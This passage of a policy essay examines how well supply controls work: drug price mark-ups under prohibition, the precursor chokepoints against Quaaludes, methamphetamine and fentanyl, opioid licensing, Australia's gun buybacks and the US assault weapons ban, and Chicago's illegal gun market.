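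Earlier researchers had estimated that cocaine cost 10 to 40 times as much as it would in a legal market, and heroin hundreds of times as much. They mostly compared street prices with the prices paid to farmers and attributed the whole gap to prohibition. Miron, in *The Effect of Drug Prohibition on Drug Prices* (2003), pointed out that legal goods have large gaps too. Cocaine sold for about 262 times the price of the coca leaf in it, but hot chocolate in a coffee bar sold for 441 times the farm price of its cocoa, beer in a bar for 556 times the price of its barley, and espresso for up to 148 times the price of its coffee. Drug dealers also avoid taxes, regulations and advertising costs, which Miron estimated roughly double the price of legal goods. He concluded that cocaine costs 2 to 4 times as much on the black market as it would in a legal one, and heroin 6 to 19 times as much.

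The bottom of Miron's range for cocaine is probably too low. It assumes that legal cocaine would have the same mark-up as espresso, which implies a price of about $60 a gram for a product made from about 50 cents' worth of leaf. But most of the price of an espresso pays for staff, equipment and rent, which would not cost more if the raw material did. Miron thought the right comparison probably lay between espresso and ground coffee from a grocery, which has a far smaller mark-up. The estimate of four times comes from comparing the price of street cocaine with that of cocaine sold legally for medicine and research, after removing a likely monopoly mark-up. That legal market is tiny and tightly controlled, so cocaine might be cheaper still in a legal mass market.

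Kuziemko and Levitt attributed a 5–15% increase in cocaine prices to a decade of tougher punishment. Prohibition itself has a far larger effect, even if it only doubles the price. Caulkins and Reuter concluded that the United States could cut its number of drug prisoners from 500,000 to 250,000 with only modest effects on drug use.

### New drugs and sudden shortages

Enforcement may achieve more against a drug that few people use yet. Buyers and sellers have trouble finding each other in a small market, and even modest policing puts each dealer at serious risk. In most mathematical models of drug epidemics, use stays low only if it starts very low. Once it reaches perhaps a tenth or a fifth of its eventual level, it tends to keep growing on its own.

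It is hard to test whether enforcement has kept drugs from reaching that point, because there is little to measure when a market never develops. Pollack and Reuter note that very few of the many new drugs developed each decade become popular, but changing fashions could explain this just as well as policing.

A large market is much harder to shrink. Caulkins and Reuter estimate that an American metropolitan area of one million people has about 3,300 cocaine sellers, while a large police crackdown arrests a few hundred people. The last clear case they know of a whole country suppressing an established drug market is communist China's campaign against opium in the 1950s, which used coercion no democracy would accept.

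Prices in established markets sometimes jump. In a shortage that lasted about 18 months in 1989–90, the price of cocaine in the United States rose by 50–100% at its peak, apparently because of American enforcement and the Colombian government's war with traffickers from Medellín. In Australia's heroin shortage of 2001, the price at least tripled and overdoses fell by as much as 80% within three months, though researchers disagree about whether enforcement caused the shortage. Even a brief shortage can save lives, but governments do not know how to produce one reliably, and nobody has seriously estimated what doing so would cost.

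### Stronger and more compact drugs

Enforcement may also change which drugs people sell. Just as bootleggers preferred whiskey to beer, drug smugglers have reason to prefer compact cocaine to bulky marijuana. In the 1980s a kilogram of marijuana sold for about $2,000, and a kilogram of pure cocaine for about $250,000.

Kleiman wondered whether the campaign against marijuana smuggling had pushed smugglers into cocaine. The Coast Guard's cocaine seizures rose from 40 pounds in 1981 to 2,509 pounds in 1986. But Reuter suggested that cocaine smugglers were moving from aircraft to boats because of tougher air enforcement. Cocaine imports also more than doubled over those years, so seizures would probably have risen anyway. People now make a similar argument about fentanyl, a synthetic opioid much stronger than heroin, although its supply has recently fallen.

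The evidence on purity is mixed. Reuter put street cocaine at about 30% pure in 1987, and Caulkins and Reuter cite a 2009 figure of 64%. The rise fits the idea that enforcement favours stronger drugs, but cocaine had also become much cheaper, which gave dealers less reason to dilute it. Sudden shortages usually lower purity, because dealers dilute the drug more heavily. Dealers also dilute cocaine as it moves toward the user, from 91% pure at export to 64% on the street, so the advantage of a compact product seems to matter mainly to smugglers.

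## Controlling drugs at the factory: Quaaludes, methamphetamine, opioids

Cocaine enforcement falls mostly on smugglers and dealers, whom the trade can replace, and coca grows on many small farms. Some other drugs, or their ingredients, come from legal factories, which a government can order to stop making them. American officials have tried to control sedatives, methamphetamine ingredients and opioid painkillers this way, with very different results.

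### How Quaaludes disappeared

Quaalude was a brand of methaqualone, a sleeping pill that the drug company William H. Rorer introduced to the United States in 1965. Rorer advertised it as having no record of addiction, and the FDA did not yet require companies to test whether their drugs were addictive. By 1972 newspapers were reporting an epidemic of abuse. Points' *Quaalude*, a historian's account, describes how the government put the drug under strict prescription controls by the end of 1973 and then kept lowering the amount that factories could legally make.

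The pills still reached the street. Thieves took them from factories and warehouses, and licensed doctors at "stress clinics" sold prescriptions for about $100 in cash. Illegal manufacturers, notably in Colombia, also made counterfeit pills from imported methaqualone powder. According to Frontline's *the quaalude lesson*, the DEA estimated in 1981 that 80–90% of the world's methaqualone production went into the illegal trade.

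Gene Haislip, then the DEA's third-ranking official, decided to target the supply of powder, which came from factories in West Germany, Austria, Hungary and China. He travelled to every country with a factory and persuaded each government to shut down the trade. The Colombians could not find another supplier and gave up. In the United States, the DEA cut the production quota to zero in 1981, and a new law banned production and sale in 1984. By then Quaaludes had almost vanished from the American market. In a survey from 2003–04, one in 25 people who had ever tried Quaaludes was under 26, compared with one in six for cocaine.

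Illegal pill-makers had no substitute for the powder. Patients had plenty of other sleeping pills to take, and doctors were already prescribing them because Quaalude had a bad reputation, so the ban deprived few patients of a treatment they needed. Only one American company was still making the prescription version.

People who had misused Quaaludes could switch to those other sedatives, so sedative misuse may have fallen much less than methaqualone use did. The drug's users were also mostly baby boomers, who were growing out of drug experimentation at about the time it disappeared, so its use might have declined somewhat anyway.

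Some methaqualone is still sold despite the controls. Its abuse and trafficking remain widespread in South Africa. In California, the DEA found three kilograms, or about 6,000 doses, at a laboratory whose services included analysing forensic evidence. West reports in *Emeryville Lab Busted in Quaalude Cartel Case* that the ring the laboratory supplied charged wealthy clients up to $35 a dose. The American campaign stopped nearly all buyers and all large-scale suppliers, but it did not prevent every sale.

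### Methamphetamine and cold medicine

When methamphetamine spread on the West Coast in the mid-1980s, Haislip and his colleagues expected to beat it the same way. Illegal producers relied on ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which only a few large manufacturers could make. But pseudoephedrine was also the active ingredient in popular cold medicines. The DEA proposed requiring customers to register at the counter and shops to limit how much each could buy. Drug companies resisted, and one of their lobbyists told PBS that the agency was overreacting and unfairly punishing a legitimate business. The federal controls that took effect in 1989 covered the bulk ingredients that large illegal producers used, but not ordinary cold medicines.

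In mid-1995 the government moved against major suppliers of methamphetamine's ingredients. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. By contrast, Kuziemko and Levitt estimate that a decade of tougher punishment raised cocaine prices by only 5–15%.

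But the effects were largely temporary. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, which summarises an investigation by The Oregonian, dates the interruption to 1995–96 and describes another in 1998–99. The newspaper's reporter wrote that crime fell each time, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. The policy was at least cheap. The DEA spent $20 million a year tracking the ingredients, compared with $700 million for destroying coca plants in South America.

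Methamphetamine producers who lost one supplier looked for another. A DEA history (2026) describes the arrest of six executives from three Canadian chemical companies, who had knowingly sold bulk pseudoephedrine to American producers. Others made small batches at home from cold medicine.

In response, states restricted sales of the medicine at different times, which let researchers compare them. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimated that the restrictions cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%, but they found no evidence of a change in the wider methamphetamine market. Home laboratories probably supplied too little of the drug for their closure to matter much to users. Closing them was still worthwhile because they left toxic waste and many had children living in them.

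Congress added national controls on the ingredients in March 2006. Home producers got around the purchase limits by sending several people to each buy a legal amount. A prescription requirement would have made this much harder, and lawmakers in 25 states tried to introduce one. Only Oregon and Mississippi had succeeded when Type Investigations (2013) reported on the campaign against the bills. The industry, which sold an estimated $605 million of pseudoephedrine products a year, had hired prominent lobbyists and paid for advertising and automated phone calls to voters.

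Meanwhile, large-scale production moved to Mexico. When the Mexican government restricted the same ingredients, producers there switched to others. Methamphetamine seizures in Pennsylvania, where the drug had once been scarce, rose by 1,500% between 2008 and 2023, according to *Changes in Stimulant Use Over Time*. A rise in seizures can result from more policing alone, but the drug also became cheaper and stronger, so supply probably grew.

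The Czech Republic had a similar experience when it restricted methamphetamine ingredients in a market of small home producers. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found no clear improvement in public health, and organised crime groups and foreign nationals became more involved in the trade.

Experts quoted by Frontline think the American methamphetamine epidemic would probably never have happened if the government had used the Quaalude strategy from the start. Bunk also blames the drug industry for the failure. The 1995 shortage supports the experts' view because it shows how much producers then depended on a few suppliers. But producers later found other ingredients, so early controls might only have delayed the epidemic. A delay could still have been valuable, because enforcement seems to achieve most while a drug has few users.

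### Licensing dangerous medicines

Governments cannot simply close the factories that make a medicine many patients need. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 instead sorts drugs into five schedules by medical value and potential for abuse. Schedule I drugs, such as heroin, have no accepted medical use in the United States. Schedule II drugs, such as the painkiller oxycodone, are legal medicines under the tightest controls. Xanax, the medicine in Alexander's comparison with AI chips, is in Schedule IV.

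The Act creates a closed chain of licence holders. Manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies and prescribing doctors must register with the DEA and keep records of what they handle. For drugs in the top two schedules, the DEA also sets a yearly production quota. Patients do not register, but they need a prescription. Pharmacies may not refill Schedule II prescriptions, so long-term patients need a new one each time they run out.

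According to the DEA, its predecessor agency already oversaw more than 500,000 registrants in the drug supply chain in the early 1970s. It had 1,361 agents in February 1972, or about one for every 370 registrants, and those agents also pursued illegal traffickers.

Licensing can leave patients with too few doctors who are allowed to treat them. Until 2023, for example, doctors needed a special registration to prescribe buprenorphine for opioid addiction, and it capped how many patients each could treat. Congress then abolished the registration. *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* (Midgette and Reuter, 2026) reports that within a year the number of prescribers rose from about 42,000 to nearly 54,000 a month, but the number of patients hardly changed. Cost and stigma apparently kept more people from treatment than the registration had.

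### OxyContin and heroin

The licensing system did not stop opioid painkillers from causing an epidemic. It can trace a pill from the factory to the pharmacy, but it relies on doctors to judge who should get one. From the 1990s, drug companies promoted painkillers such as OxyContin, a long-acting form of oxycodone, and doctors prescribed far more of them. Some clinics sold prescriptions for cash, as the stress clinics had done with Quaaludes. Some patients collected prescriptions from several doctors at once, and many people took or bought pills from a friend or relative. The quotas did little to stop this, because the DEA set them to meet medical demand, which it judged partly from past sales.

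OxyContin tablets held a large dose meant to last about twelve hours, and users could get it all at once by crushing the tablet. In 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced them with tablets that were much harder to crush. Misuse of OxyContin fell, but many users switched to heroin. Economists have tested this by comparing states. The new tablet reached every state at the same time, and its effect should have been largest where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Heroin deaths did rise most in those states. Heroin dealers may have been expanding there for other reasons, but the timing makes the new tablet a likely cause.

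Tighter control of painkillers also seems to have kept other people from starting on opioids. According to Inter-American Dialogue's *The Surprising Factors Behind the Decline in the Fentanyl Epidemic* (2026), desperate users moved to heroin and then to fentanyl, but many people who would once have begun with pills never took opioids at all. Opioid prescriptions dispensed per 100 Americans fell from 46.8 in 2019 to 37.5 in 2023.

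Dowell, Nataraj and colleagues (2025), in *Why have overdose deaths decreased?*, estimated how these changes affected deaths. About 497,000 Americans died of opioid overdoses from 2016 to 2023. There would have been about 110,000 more deaths if the number of people at risk had stayed at its 2016 level, and 260,000 fewer if fentanyl had not become more common in overdoses. Tighter prescribing accounts for only part of the 110,000, because the number of people at risk also fell as users died.

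### Was there a fentanyl supply shock?

Hospitals use fentanyl legally as a painkiller, but most of the fentanyl that kills Americans comes from illegal producers in Mexico. *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) traces this to a 2018 ban on fentanyl production in China, which gave Mexican producers an opening. They still bought their ingredients from China.

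Deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, fell from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024, according to congressional testimony by Liu (2026). Hardly anyone had expected so large a drop. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) argued that a major disruption in supply, possibly caused by Chinese government action, sharply reduced deaths. Reuter, Caulkins and Pollack, who co-wrote the paper, had spent years documenting how little drug enforcement usually achieves.

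Several kinds of evidence pointed to a shortage:

- The purity of fentanyl powder fell from about 25% in 2023 to 11% by the end of 2024.
- Fentanyl seizures fell by 37%.
- Users of the website Reddit posted more complaints about shortages from July 2023 onward.
- Deaths also fell in Canada, where domestic criminals make most of the fentanyl but, like the Mexican producers, use Chinese ingredients.

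The street price did not rise during the shortage, but purity fell by more than half, so the price per pure gram more than doubled. Demand may also have fallen.

China's role is less certain than the shortage itself. The United States and China reached their formal agreement on fentanyl ingredients in November 2023, several months after deaths began to fall, and critics doubt that China acted effectively before then. The DEA did report that Mexican producers had trouble getting key ingredients in 2024. Caulkins told the Inter-American Dialogue that it was a puzzle why the producers had not found another source.

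Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, challenged the purity evidence by looking at each region separately. If purity drives deaths, they reasoned, deaths should have risen when purity rose as well as fallen when it fell. National purity doubled between July 2022 and September 2023, then fell by more than half over the following year. The fentanyl death rate changed as follows:

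| Region | While purity doubled | While purity fell by more than half |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20% | −49% |
| Midwest | −45% | −48% |
| South | −15% | −47% |
| West | +9% | −44% |

Deaths rose with purity only in the West. Dasgupta and colleagues also showed that the death rate correlated more closely with inflation and consumer confidence, which have no direct effect on overdoses, than it did with purity in the Science study. Many things rose and fell together during and after the pandemic, so a correlation between two of them is weak evidence that one caused the other.

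They found a flaw in the purity figures too. In 2023 the DEA began concentrating on seizures of more than 800 grams, which tend to be purer than street drugs, so part of the recorded rise and fall may reflect a change in which samples the agency tested. This weakens the argument for a supply shock, but also the regional test, which used the same figures. The test also doesn't explain the Reddit posts or the fall in seizures.

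Dahlen, Lei and colleagues (2026) used a different measure in *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality*, the share of drug seizures that contained any fentanyl. That share fell from 28.8% to 23.2%, which they associated with about 340 fewer deaths a month, or 9% of the total decline in deaths. That figure probably misses much of the effect of any supply shock, because the measure counts a bag of powder as fentanyl whether it is 25% pure or 11%.

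### Rival explanations for the fall in deaths

Some researchers credit naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses and went on sale without a prescription in 2023. Midgette and Reuter doubt it explains much. An early study found only about 9% of pharmacies stocked it. Among ambulance calls involving naloxone, the share in which someone had already given the medicine rose only from about 16% to 20%. The number of these calls also fell by 25–30%, which suggests that fewer people were overdosing.

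A change in what dealers mix with fentanyl may have mattered more. The share of fentanyl powder containing xylazine, an animal tranquilliser, rose from about 20% to almost 40% in two years. Xylazine causes severe wounds and a poor high. In one set of interviews, 46 of 52 users said they had responded by taking less, changing how they took the drug or stopping. The evidence for this explanation comes mostly from interviews.

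Dowell and colleagues suggest that fentanyl had finished replacing heroin. Deaths rise quickly while heroin users are encountering fentanyl for the first time, and once nearly all of them have switched, few are left to encounter it. This would explain why deaths fell earlier in the East, where fentanyl arrived first. Dasgupta counts 45 states where the death rate peaked before mid-2023, which is hard to reconcile with a single shock that year. Midgette and Reuter answer that the 2023 downturn accelerated the decline in states already past their peak and reversed the rise in the others.

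Dasgupta and colleagues also point to a general recovery from the pandemic, since violent crime, suicides and road deaths fell too. But overdose deaths that did not involve fentanyl have stayed at about 21,000–22,000 a year since 2018. A recovery that made all drug users safer should have reduced those deaths too, so the main cause was probably specific to fentanyl.

A supply disruption therefore probably contributed to the decline, though nobody has convincingly measured how much. Reuter himself, writing with Midgette, expects the full explanation to combine changes in supply and users' behaviour with the work of local health organisations.

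The decline may not last everywhere. Overdose deaths fell by another 12% in the year to March 2026, but Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, reports that they rose in 430 counties. Tanz, Whitley and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine*, tracked fentanyl in the urine of people in addiction treatment. By the third quarter of 2026, concentrations were 34–65% lower than in early 2023 in every region except the West. In the West, they fell by 59% until late 2024, then more than tripled, ending about 50% above their early-2023 level. Over roughly the same period, powder replaced weaker counterfeit pills there.

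### Why some chokepoints held

Only a small number of factories made methaqualone powder or pseudoephedrine, so the number of producers cannot explain why one campaign succeeded and the other failed. The number of governments that have to cooperate may matter more. China has thousands of companies that make drug ingredients, and many experts doubted that it could control them. If the Science study is right about China's role, one determined government restrained that entire industry.

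Countries cooperate more readily when they give up little by doing so. Fentanyl ingredients are a tiny part of the Chinese economy, and Beijing may have decided that restricting them was an easy way to improve relations with Washington. But few countries have the regulatory capacity to enforce such controls on a large scale, as Driscoll (2026) notes in a University of Maryland article on the study.

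Substitutes can make a drug easier or harder to control, depending on who has them. Methaqualone was easy to ban partly because patients could take other sleeping pills. Methamphetamine was hard to suppress because producers could switch to other ingredients. Similarly, OxyContin users could switch to heroin. The makers of cold medicine had the most to lose from strict controls, and they had the money to fight those controls for two decades.

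Even a chokepoint that eventually fails can give a government time to reduce demand. Vangelov and colleagues expect traffickers to keep trying to rebuild the fentanyl trade as long as people want the drug, and recommend expanding treatment and prevention while it is scarce.

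## Gun control in Australia and the United States

Once the methaqualone factories had closed, users soon finished the Quaaludes already on the street, but guns last much longer. The Stanford law professor John Kaplan (1979) observed in *Controlling Firearms* that someone who uses an illegal drug rarely has more than a few weeks' supply, while a gun stays dangerous for decades. A government that bans a kind of gun therefore also has to decide what to do about the guns people already own. Australia bought them back in 1996 and 1997. The United States mostly regulates sales, and when Congress banned some guns in 1994, it let owners keep the ones they had.

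### What Australia banned and bought

On April 28, 1996, a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania with a semi-automatic rifle, which reloads itself after each shot. Within 12 days, Australia's federal and state governments settled on the National Firearms Agreement. According to *The main reforms*, a chapter published by Sydney University Press, the agreement banned the import, sale and possession of semi-automatic rifles and pump-action shotguns. A few owners, such as some farmers, could still get licences for the less powerful types. The agreement also set new rules on licensing, registration, training and safe storage for guns that stayed legal.

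Owners had 12 months to hand in banned guns for payment, after which keeping one was a serious crime (Peters 2013, *Rational Firearm Regulation*). The Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* reports that owners surrendered about 640,000 guns. To pay for the scheme, the government raised a health levy for one year and expected the increase to bring in about A$500 million. The Daily Aus' *NSW becomes first state to roll out gun buyback scheme* puts the cost of the guns at about A$300 million, or roughly A$460 each.

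Nobody knows how many owners complied, because nobody knew how many banned guns there were. The NCJRS abstract of a study by Peter Reuter and Jenny Mouzos puts compliance at 40–80%, most likely about three-quarters. If the 640,000 guns handed in were three-quarters of the total, owners kept about 210,000. They would have kept 160,000 at 80% compliance and 960,000 at 40%.

The Advertiser's *End to Gun Buyback Chase* (1999) reported that police in South Australia spent two years looking for the guns that owners had kept, then gave up with hundreds still in circulation.

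New Zealand had even more trouble measuring compliance when it banned most semi-automatic guns after the 2019 Christchurch mosque shootings. Owners handed in 61,332 guns, but estimates of the number they should have handed in ran from 55,000 to 240,000. COLFO, a gun owners' group, gives these figures in *A-G Report Says No Evidence To Back Up Safety Claims*, its response to an official audit. The Office of the Auditor-General also found compliance hard to determine. A gun register would have helped, but a government has to set one up in advance.

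*Australia* (Reuter and Mouzos, 2003) describes the country's scheme as a massive buyback of "low-risk guns". Criminals generally prefer handguns, which are easier to hide, but the 1996 ban covered rifles and shotguns. Targeting those guns made the ban easier to carry out but limited how much ordinary gun crime it could prevent.

### Did Australia's gun deaths fall because of the law?

The strongest evidence concerns mass shootings. Australia had 13 in the 18 years before the reforms and none in the decade after them, according to the NSW Government's *National Gun Buyback Scheme in NSW*. If shootings had continued at random at the old average rate, the expected number for that decade would have been about seven, and the chance of none roughly 1 in 1,400.

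That calculation assumes that each mass shooting is independent of the others and that nothing else changed. But mass shootings can come in clusters, as killers imitate each other, and a cluster can end without a new law. McPhedran and Baker made a related objection in 2011 by comparing Australia with New Zealand, which also went many years without a mass shooting after 1997 while still allowing many of the guns that Australia had banned. New Zealand has so few people, though, that a long gap there is much less surprising. Australia's gap ended in 2018, when a man in Western Australia shot six members of his family and himself.

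Suicides make up most of Australia's gun deaths, and researchers disagree more about those:

- Leigh and Neill (2010) compared states where owners had handed in many guns per person with states where they had handed in few. They estimated that the buyback cut gun suicides by almost 80%, with no significant change in other suicides. Their estimate for gun homicides was about as large but much less certain.
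- Chapman, Alpers and Jones (2016) found that the rate of gun deaths fell by about 3% a year before the reforms and 4.9% a year afterwards. But suicides and homicides without guns also began falling, so they concluded that they could not attribute the change to the law.
- Baker and McPhedran (2007) projected the earlier trends forward. Gun homicides fell no faster than the projection. Gun suicides did, but Baker and McPhedran doubted that the law was the reason because other suicides also fell.
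- Lee and Suardi (2010) searched the national figures for a sudden break around the time of the reforms and found no sign of a large effect on either suicides or homicides.

These studies use much the same data on deaths but rest on different assumptions about what would have happened without the law. Gun deaths were already falling, so a researcher who expects that decline to continue credits the law only if deaths fell faster afterwards. A test for a sudden break can also miss the effect of a law that works gradually, as this one probably did, since owners surrendered guns over a year and the licensing rules kept out new owners for years afterwards. Leigh and Neill avoid some of these problems by comparing states, but Australia has only eight states and territories, so a few small ones with unusual figures can change the result a lot.

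The fall in other suicides could mean that something else, such as better suicide prevention, was reducing all suicides. But it also counts against the theory that people who lost their guns killed themselves another way. The reforms probably reduced gun suicides and mass shootings, although the 80% figure looks too high for suicides. Their effect on homicide is unclear, partly because Australia had few gun homicides before the reforms.

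### Australia after the Bondi Beach attack

Australians now own more guns than they did before Port Arthur. The Point, an outlet of the Australia Institute think tank, reports that private owners had 3.2 million guns in 1996, including illegal ones, and 2.5 million after the buyback. In January 2026, the Department of Home Affairs' *Record number of firearms in Australia show need for gun reform laws* reported 4,113,735 guns and 929,741 licences, or more than four guns per licence. Because the population has grown by about half since 1996, the number of guns per 100 people is still slightly lower, at about 15 compared with 17. The 1996 agreement removed a class of guns, and owners later bought large numbers of other kinds.

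On December 14, 2025, a father and son killed 15 people at a Jewish event at Bondi Beach in Sydney. One of them had a valid licence and owned six guns, according to BOOM's *Australian Govt Announces National Gun Buyback After Bondi Beach Terror Attack*. Ten days later, the state of New South Wales passed a law limiting most recreational hunters to four guns, and farmers and sport shooters generally to ten. Collectors and dealers have no limit. The law also puts pump-action and some other fast-firing guns in a more restricted licence category. The NSW Government lists these provisions as not yet in force. A four-gun limit would still have allowed the licensed attacker four guns, so checks on who gets a licence may matter more in a case like his.

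In January 2026, the Australian Parliament passed the *Combatting Antisemitism, Hate and Extremism (Firearms and Customs Laws) Act 2026*, which lets licensing authorities request background checks that draw on assessments by the domestic intelligence agency. The Act also tightened import rules and set up a national buyback, in which the federal government reimburses states for part of what they pay gun owners.

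New South Wales began buying guns on November 2, 2026, at standard prices of A$450 to A$1,000 each, with up to A$10,000 for valuable guns from early 2027. The new rules affect up to 274,000 guns, or 24% of the state's registered guns, and about 50,000 licence holders, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *NSW first to get national gun buyback underway*. Buying all of these guns at the standard prices would cost between A$123 million and A$274 million. In the first month, owners surrendered 1,949 guns and applied to surrender 8,946 more, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). Together these are about 4% of the affected guns, but police stations are joining the scheme in stages and owners have a year to apply, so it is too early to call this poor compliance.

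Getting the states to cooperate has been harder than in 1996, when all of them agreed. Only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory have joined the national scheme. Western Australia had already run its own buybacks, which collected 83,764 guns by January 2026, according to the WA Government's *Buyback ends with more than 83,000 firearms surrendered*. Other states have refused to take part. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, warned that "gun laws are only as strong as the weakest state". New England Times' *NSW gun buyback announced amid state and federal repeal push* (2026) reported that some politicians are trying to repeal the new laws and that a shooters' group predicts the buyback will feed a black market.

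Critics also question whether the scheme is buying the right guns. The government first promised to buy illegal guns too, in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Albanese Labor Government will establish a National Gun Buyback Scheme*. It now pays only for lawfully held guns, though anyone can surrender an illegal gun without penalty, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *National Gun Buyback Scheme*. *None of them* (Perez, 2026) reports that the NSW police minister told a radio interviewer she believed none of the surrendered guns would have been used in crime.

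The government answers that thieves supply much of the illegal market by stealing legally owned guns. In New South Wales, owners report slightly more than one stolen gun a day. If thieves take the 274,000 affected guns as often as any others, removing them all would prevent roughly 90 thefts a year. Even that estimate may be too high, because a burglar who finds four guns in a safe instead of eight would still steal guns.

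### American sales rules and the existing stock

The United States has no national gun register, so researchers estimate the number of guns from surveys and production figures. The Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, estimated that there were 393 million in 2017, or about 120 guns for every 100 people. Australia's buyback removed about a fifth of the country's guns. Buying a fifth of American guns at $500 each would cost about $39 billion, even if every owner cooperated.

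American law is instead meant to keep guns from people considered dangerous, mainly children and people with serious criminal records, while letting most other adults buy them. Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, anyone "engaged in the business" of selling guns needs a federal licence. Since 1994, licensed dealers have had to run background checks on buyers. Federal law does not require private owners who sell guns only occasionally to have a licence or run checks. They must only avoid knowingly supplying someone who is barred from having a gun. Some states also require checks on private sales.

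In a national survey by Miller, Hepburn and Azrael (2017), 22% of owners who had recently acquired a gun had done so without a background check. The checks still seem to keep criminals away from licensed dealers. Cook and Ludwig find in *Transactions Costs in the Underground Gun Market* that young people and criminals rarely buy from dealers, largely because they would fail the check. They get guns from relatives, acquaintances and street sellers instead.

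All of these sources draw on the existing stock of guns. *Underground Gun Markets* (Cook, Ludwig and colleagues, 2007) cites estimates from the 1990s that Americans sold each other 2 to 3 million used guns a year and that thieves stole more than 500,000. At that rate, American thieves took almost as many guns each year as Australia bought in its entire buyback.

### The assault weapons ban of 1994 to 2004

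In September 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic guns, which it called assault weapons. The law named some models, such as the Colt AR-15 and the Uzi, and banned copies of them. It also banned other guns by their features. A semi-automatic rifle with a detachable magazine, for example, counted as an assault weapon if it had at least two features from a list of five:

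- a folding or telescoping stock
- a prominent pistol grip
- a bayonet mount
- a flash suppressor, or a barrel threaded to take one
- a grenade launcher

Most of these features have little effect on how fast or accurately a rifle fires. Manufacturers could remove the bayonet mount and flash suppressor and legally sell a rifle that worked much the same. People now cite this history in arguments over how to define the AI systems a ban would cover.

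The law also banned new magazines holding more than ten rounds. This rule had a more practical purpose, since a larger magazine lets someone fire more shots without reloading.

Owners could keep and resell any gun or magazine made before the ban, so the industry had a reason to build up the stock that the law was meant to limit. In *Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban* (1999), Roth and Koper found that prices of the banned guns rose by about half while Congress debated the law. Manufacturers responded by making more than an extra year's supply before it took effect, and prices then fell almost to their earlier level.

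Koper's 2004 evaluation for the US Justice Department, *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*, found that assault weapons were used in only about 2–8% of gun crimes before the ban. In the cities Koper studied, their share of crime guns then fell by between 17% and 72%. But criminals' use of other guns with large magazines held steady or rose, at least through the late 1990s. Americans already owned about 25 million guns with large magazines in 1994, and dealers could still import magazines made before the ban. Koper concluded that he could not clearly credit the ban with any of the decade's fall in gun violence. He expected renewing it to have a small effect at best, perhaps too small to measure. Congress let the ban expire in September 2004.

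The ban left tens of millions of magazines in circulation and lasted only ten years. A longer ban might have done more, because old magazines gradually break or disappear.

Later research has not settled the question. In the 2024 edition of *The Science of Gun Policy*, its review of studies of American gun laws, RAND rated the evidence on whether assault weapons bans affect mass shootings as inconclusive. The studies were too weak or contradictory to show an effect in either direction. RAND found limited evidence that bans on large magazines reduce mass shootings, and moderate evidence that background checks by dealers reduce gun homicides. It gave its highest grade to the evidence that laws requiring owners to store guns away from children reduce deaths among young people.

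### Buying a gun illegally in Chicago

The United States has so many guns that one might expect illegal buyers to find them easily. The 1993 Los Angeles Times article predicted that black markets for guns would be at least as hard to suppress as those for drugs, because people want guns even more desperately than drugs. Cook and colleagues tested the idea in Chicago, which had banned most handguns in 1982 and had almost no gun shops.

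One of the researchers, the sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh, interviewed about 500 people in a poor part of Chicago's South Side, including gang members, thieves, sex workers, gun suppliers and the local brokers who arrange sales. The interviewees were not a random sample, so the researchers compared their answers with police records and with surveys of people under arrest in 22 cities.

Young buyers outside gangs paid $250 to $400 for low-quality pistols that sold legally for $50 to $100. This mark-up of roughly three to five times is similar to or a little higher than the two to four times that Miron estimated for cocaine. The mark-up on ammunition was much higher. One buyer paid $50 for ten bullets, which was 50 times the legal price.

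Buyers also had trouble completing a purchase. Brokers charged $30 to $50 a sale, and 30–40% of the deals they attempted fell through. Sometimes the supplier had no gun, the two sides could not agree on where to meet, or the broker suspected that the customer was a police officer. Only one of 17 regular thieves thought he could find a gun in less than a week.

Cook and colleagues attribute these problems to the market being both illegal and small. They estimated its size from the brokers' accounts. About 34 brokers each arranged around 16 sales a year, or 544 in total. Suppliers made up to 80% of their sales through brokers, which implies at least 680 sales by suppliers. Suppliers accounted for about half of all gun sales, so the neighbourhood had roughly 1,400 a year, compared with at least 200,000 cocaine sales.

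Buyers and sellers of illegal guns have trouble finding each other because neither can advertise and a buyer may need only one gun for years. A cocaine user, by contrast, buys again within days and gets to know several dealers. When a seller leaves the gun market, the remaining buyers have more trouble finding anyone to buy from, so some give up, which makes selling less worthwhile. Caulkins and Reuter rely on much the same effect when they argue that policing works best against a new drug with few users.

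Drug gangs could easily have sold guns to their existing customers, but they mostly chose not to. Police tolerated a good deal of drug dealing but cracked down on a gang when they found its members with guns. Gun sales brought in too little money to justify risking the drug business. Some gang leaders told the police about young members who carried guns without permission.

The handgun ban itself seems to have done less. Cook and colleagues estimated gun ownership from the share of suicides committed with a gun, which closely follows ownership in surveys. After the ban, that share fell by 4.3 percentage points in Chicago's county, but by 8.8 points in the neighbouring counties, which had no such ban. Chicago already had few gun owners, and its police had concentrated on guns for decades. The Supreme Court effectively ended the ban in 2010.

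Many people got guns without using this market. Among the young gun owners outside gangs, 40% had got theirs from a relative and only 6% from a broker. Others joined a gang partly to get access to a gun. Home-made guns without serial numbers have since become another source. But guns were also hard to find in the other cities surveyed, where about 60% of arrested people who had never owned a gun but might want one thought getting one would take at least a week.

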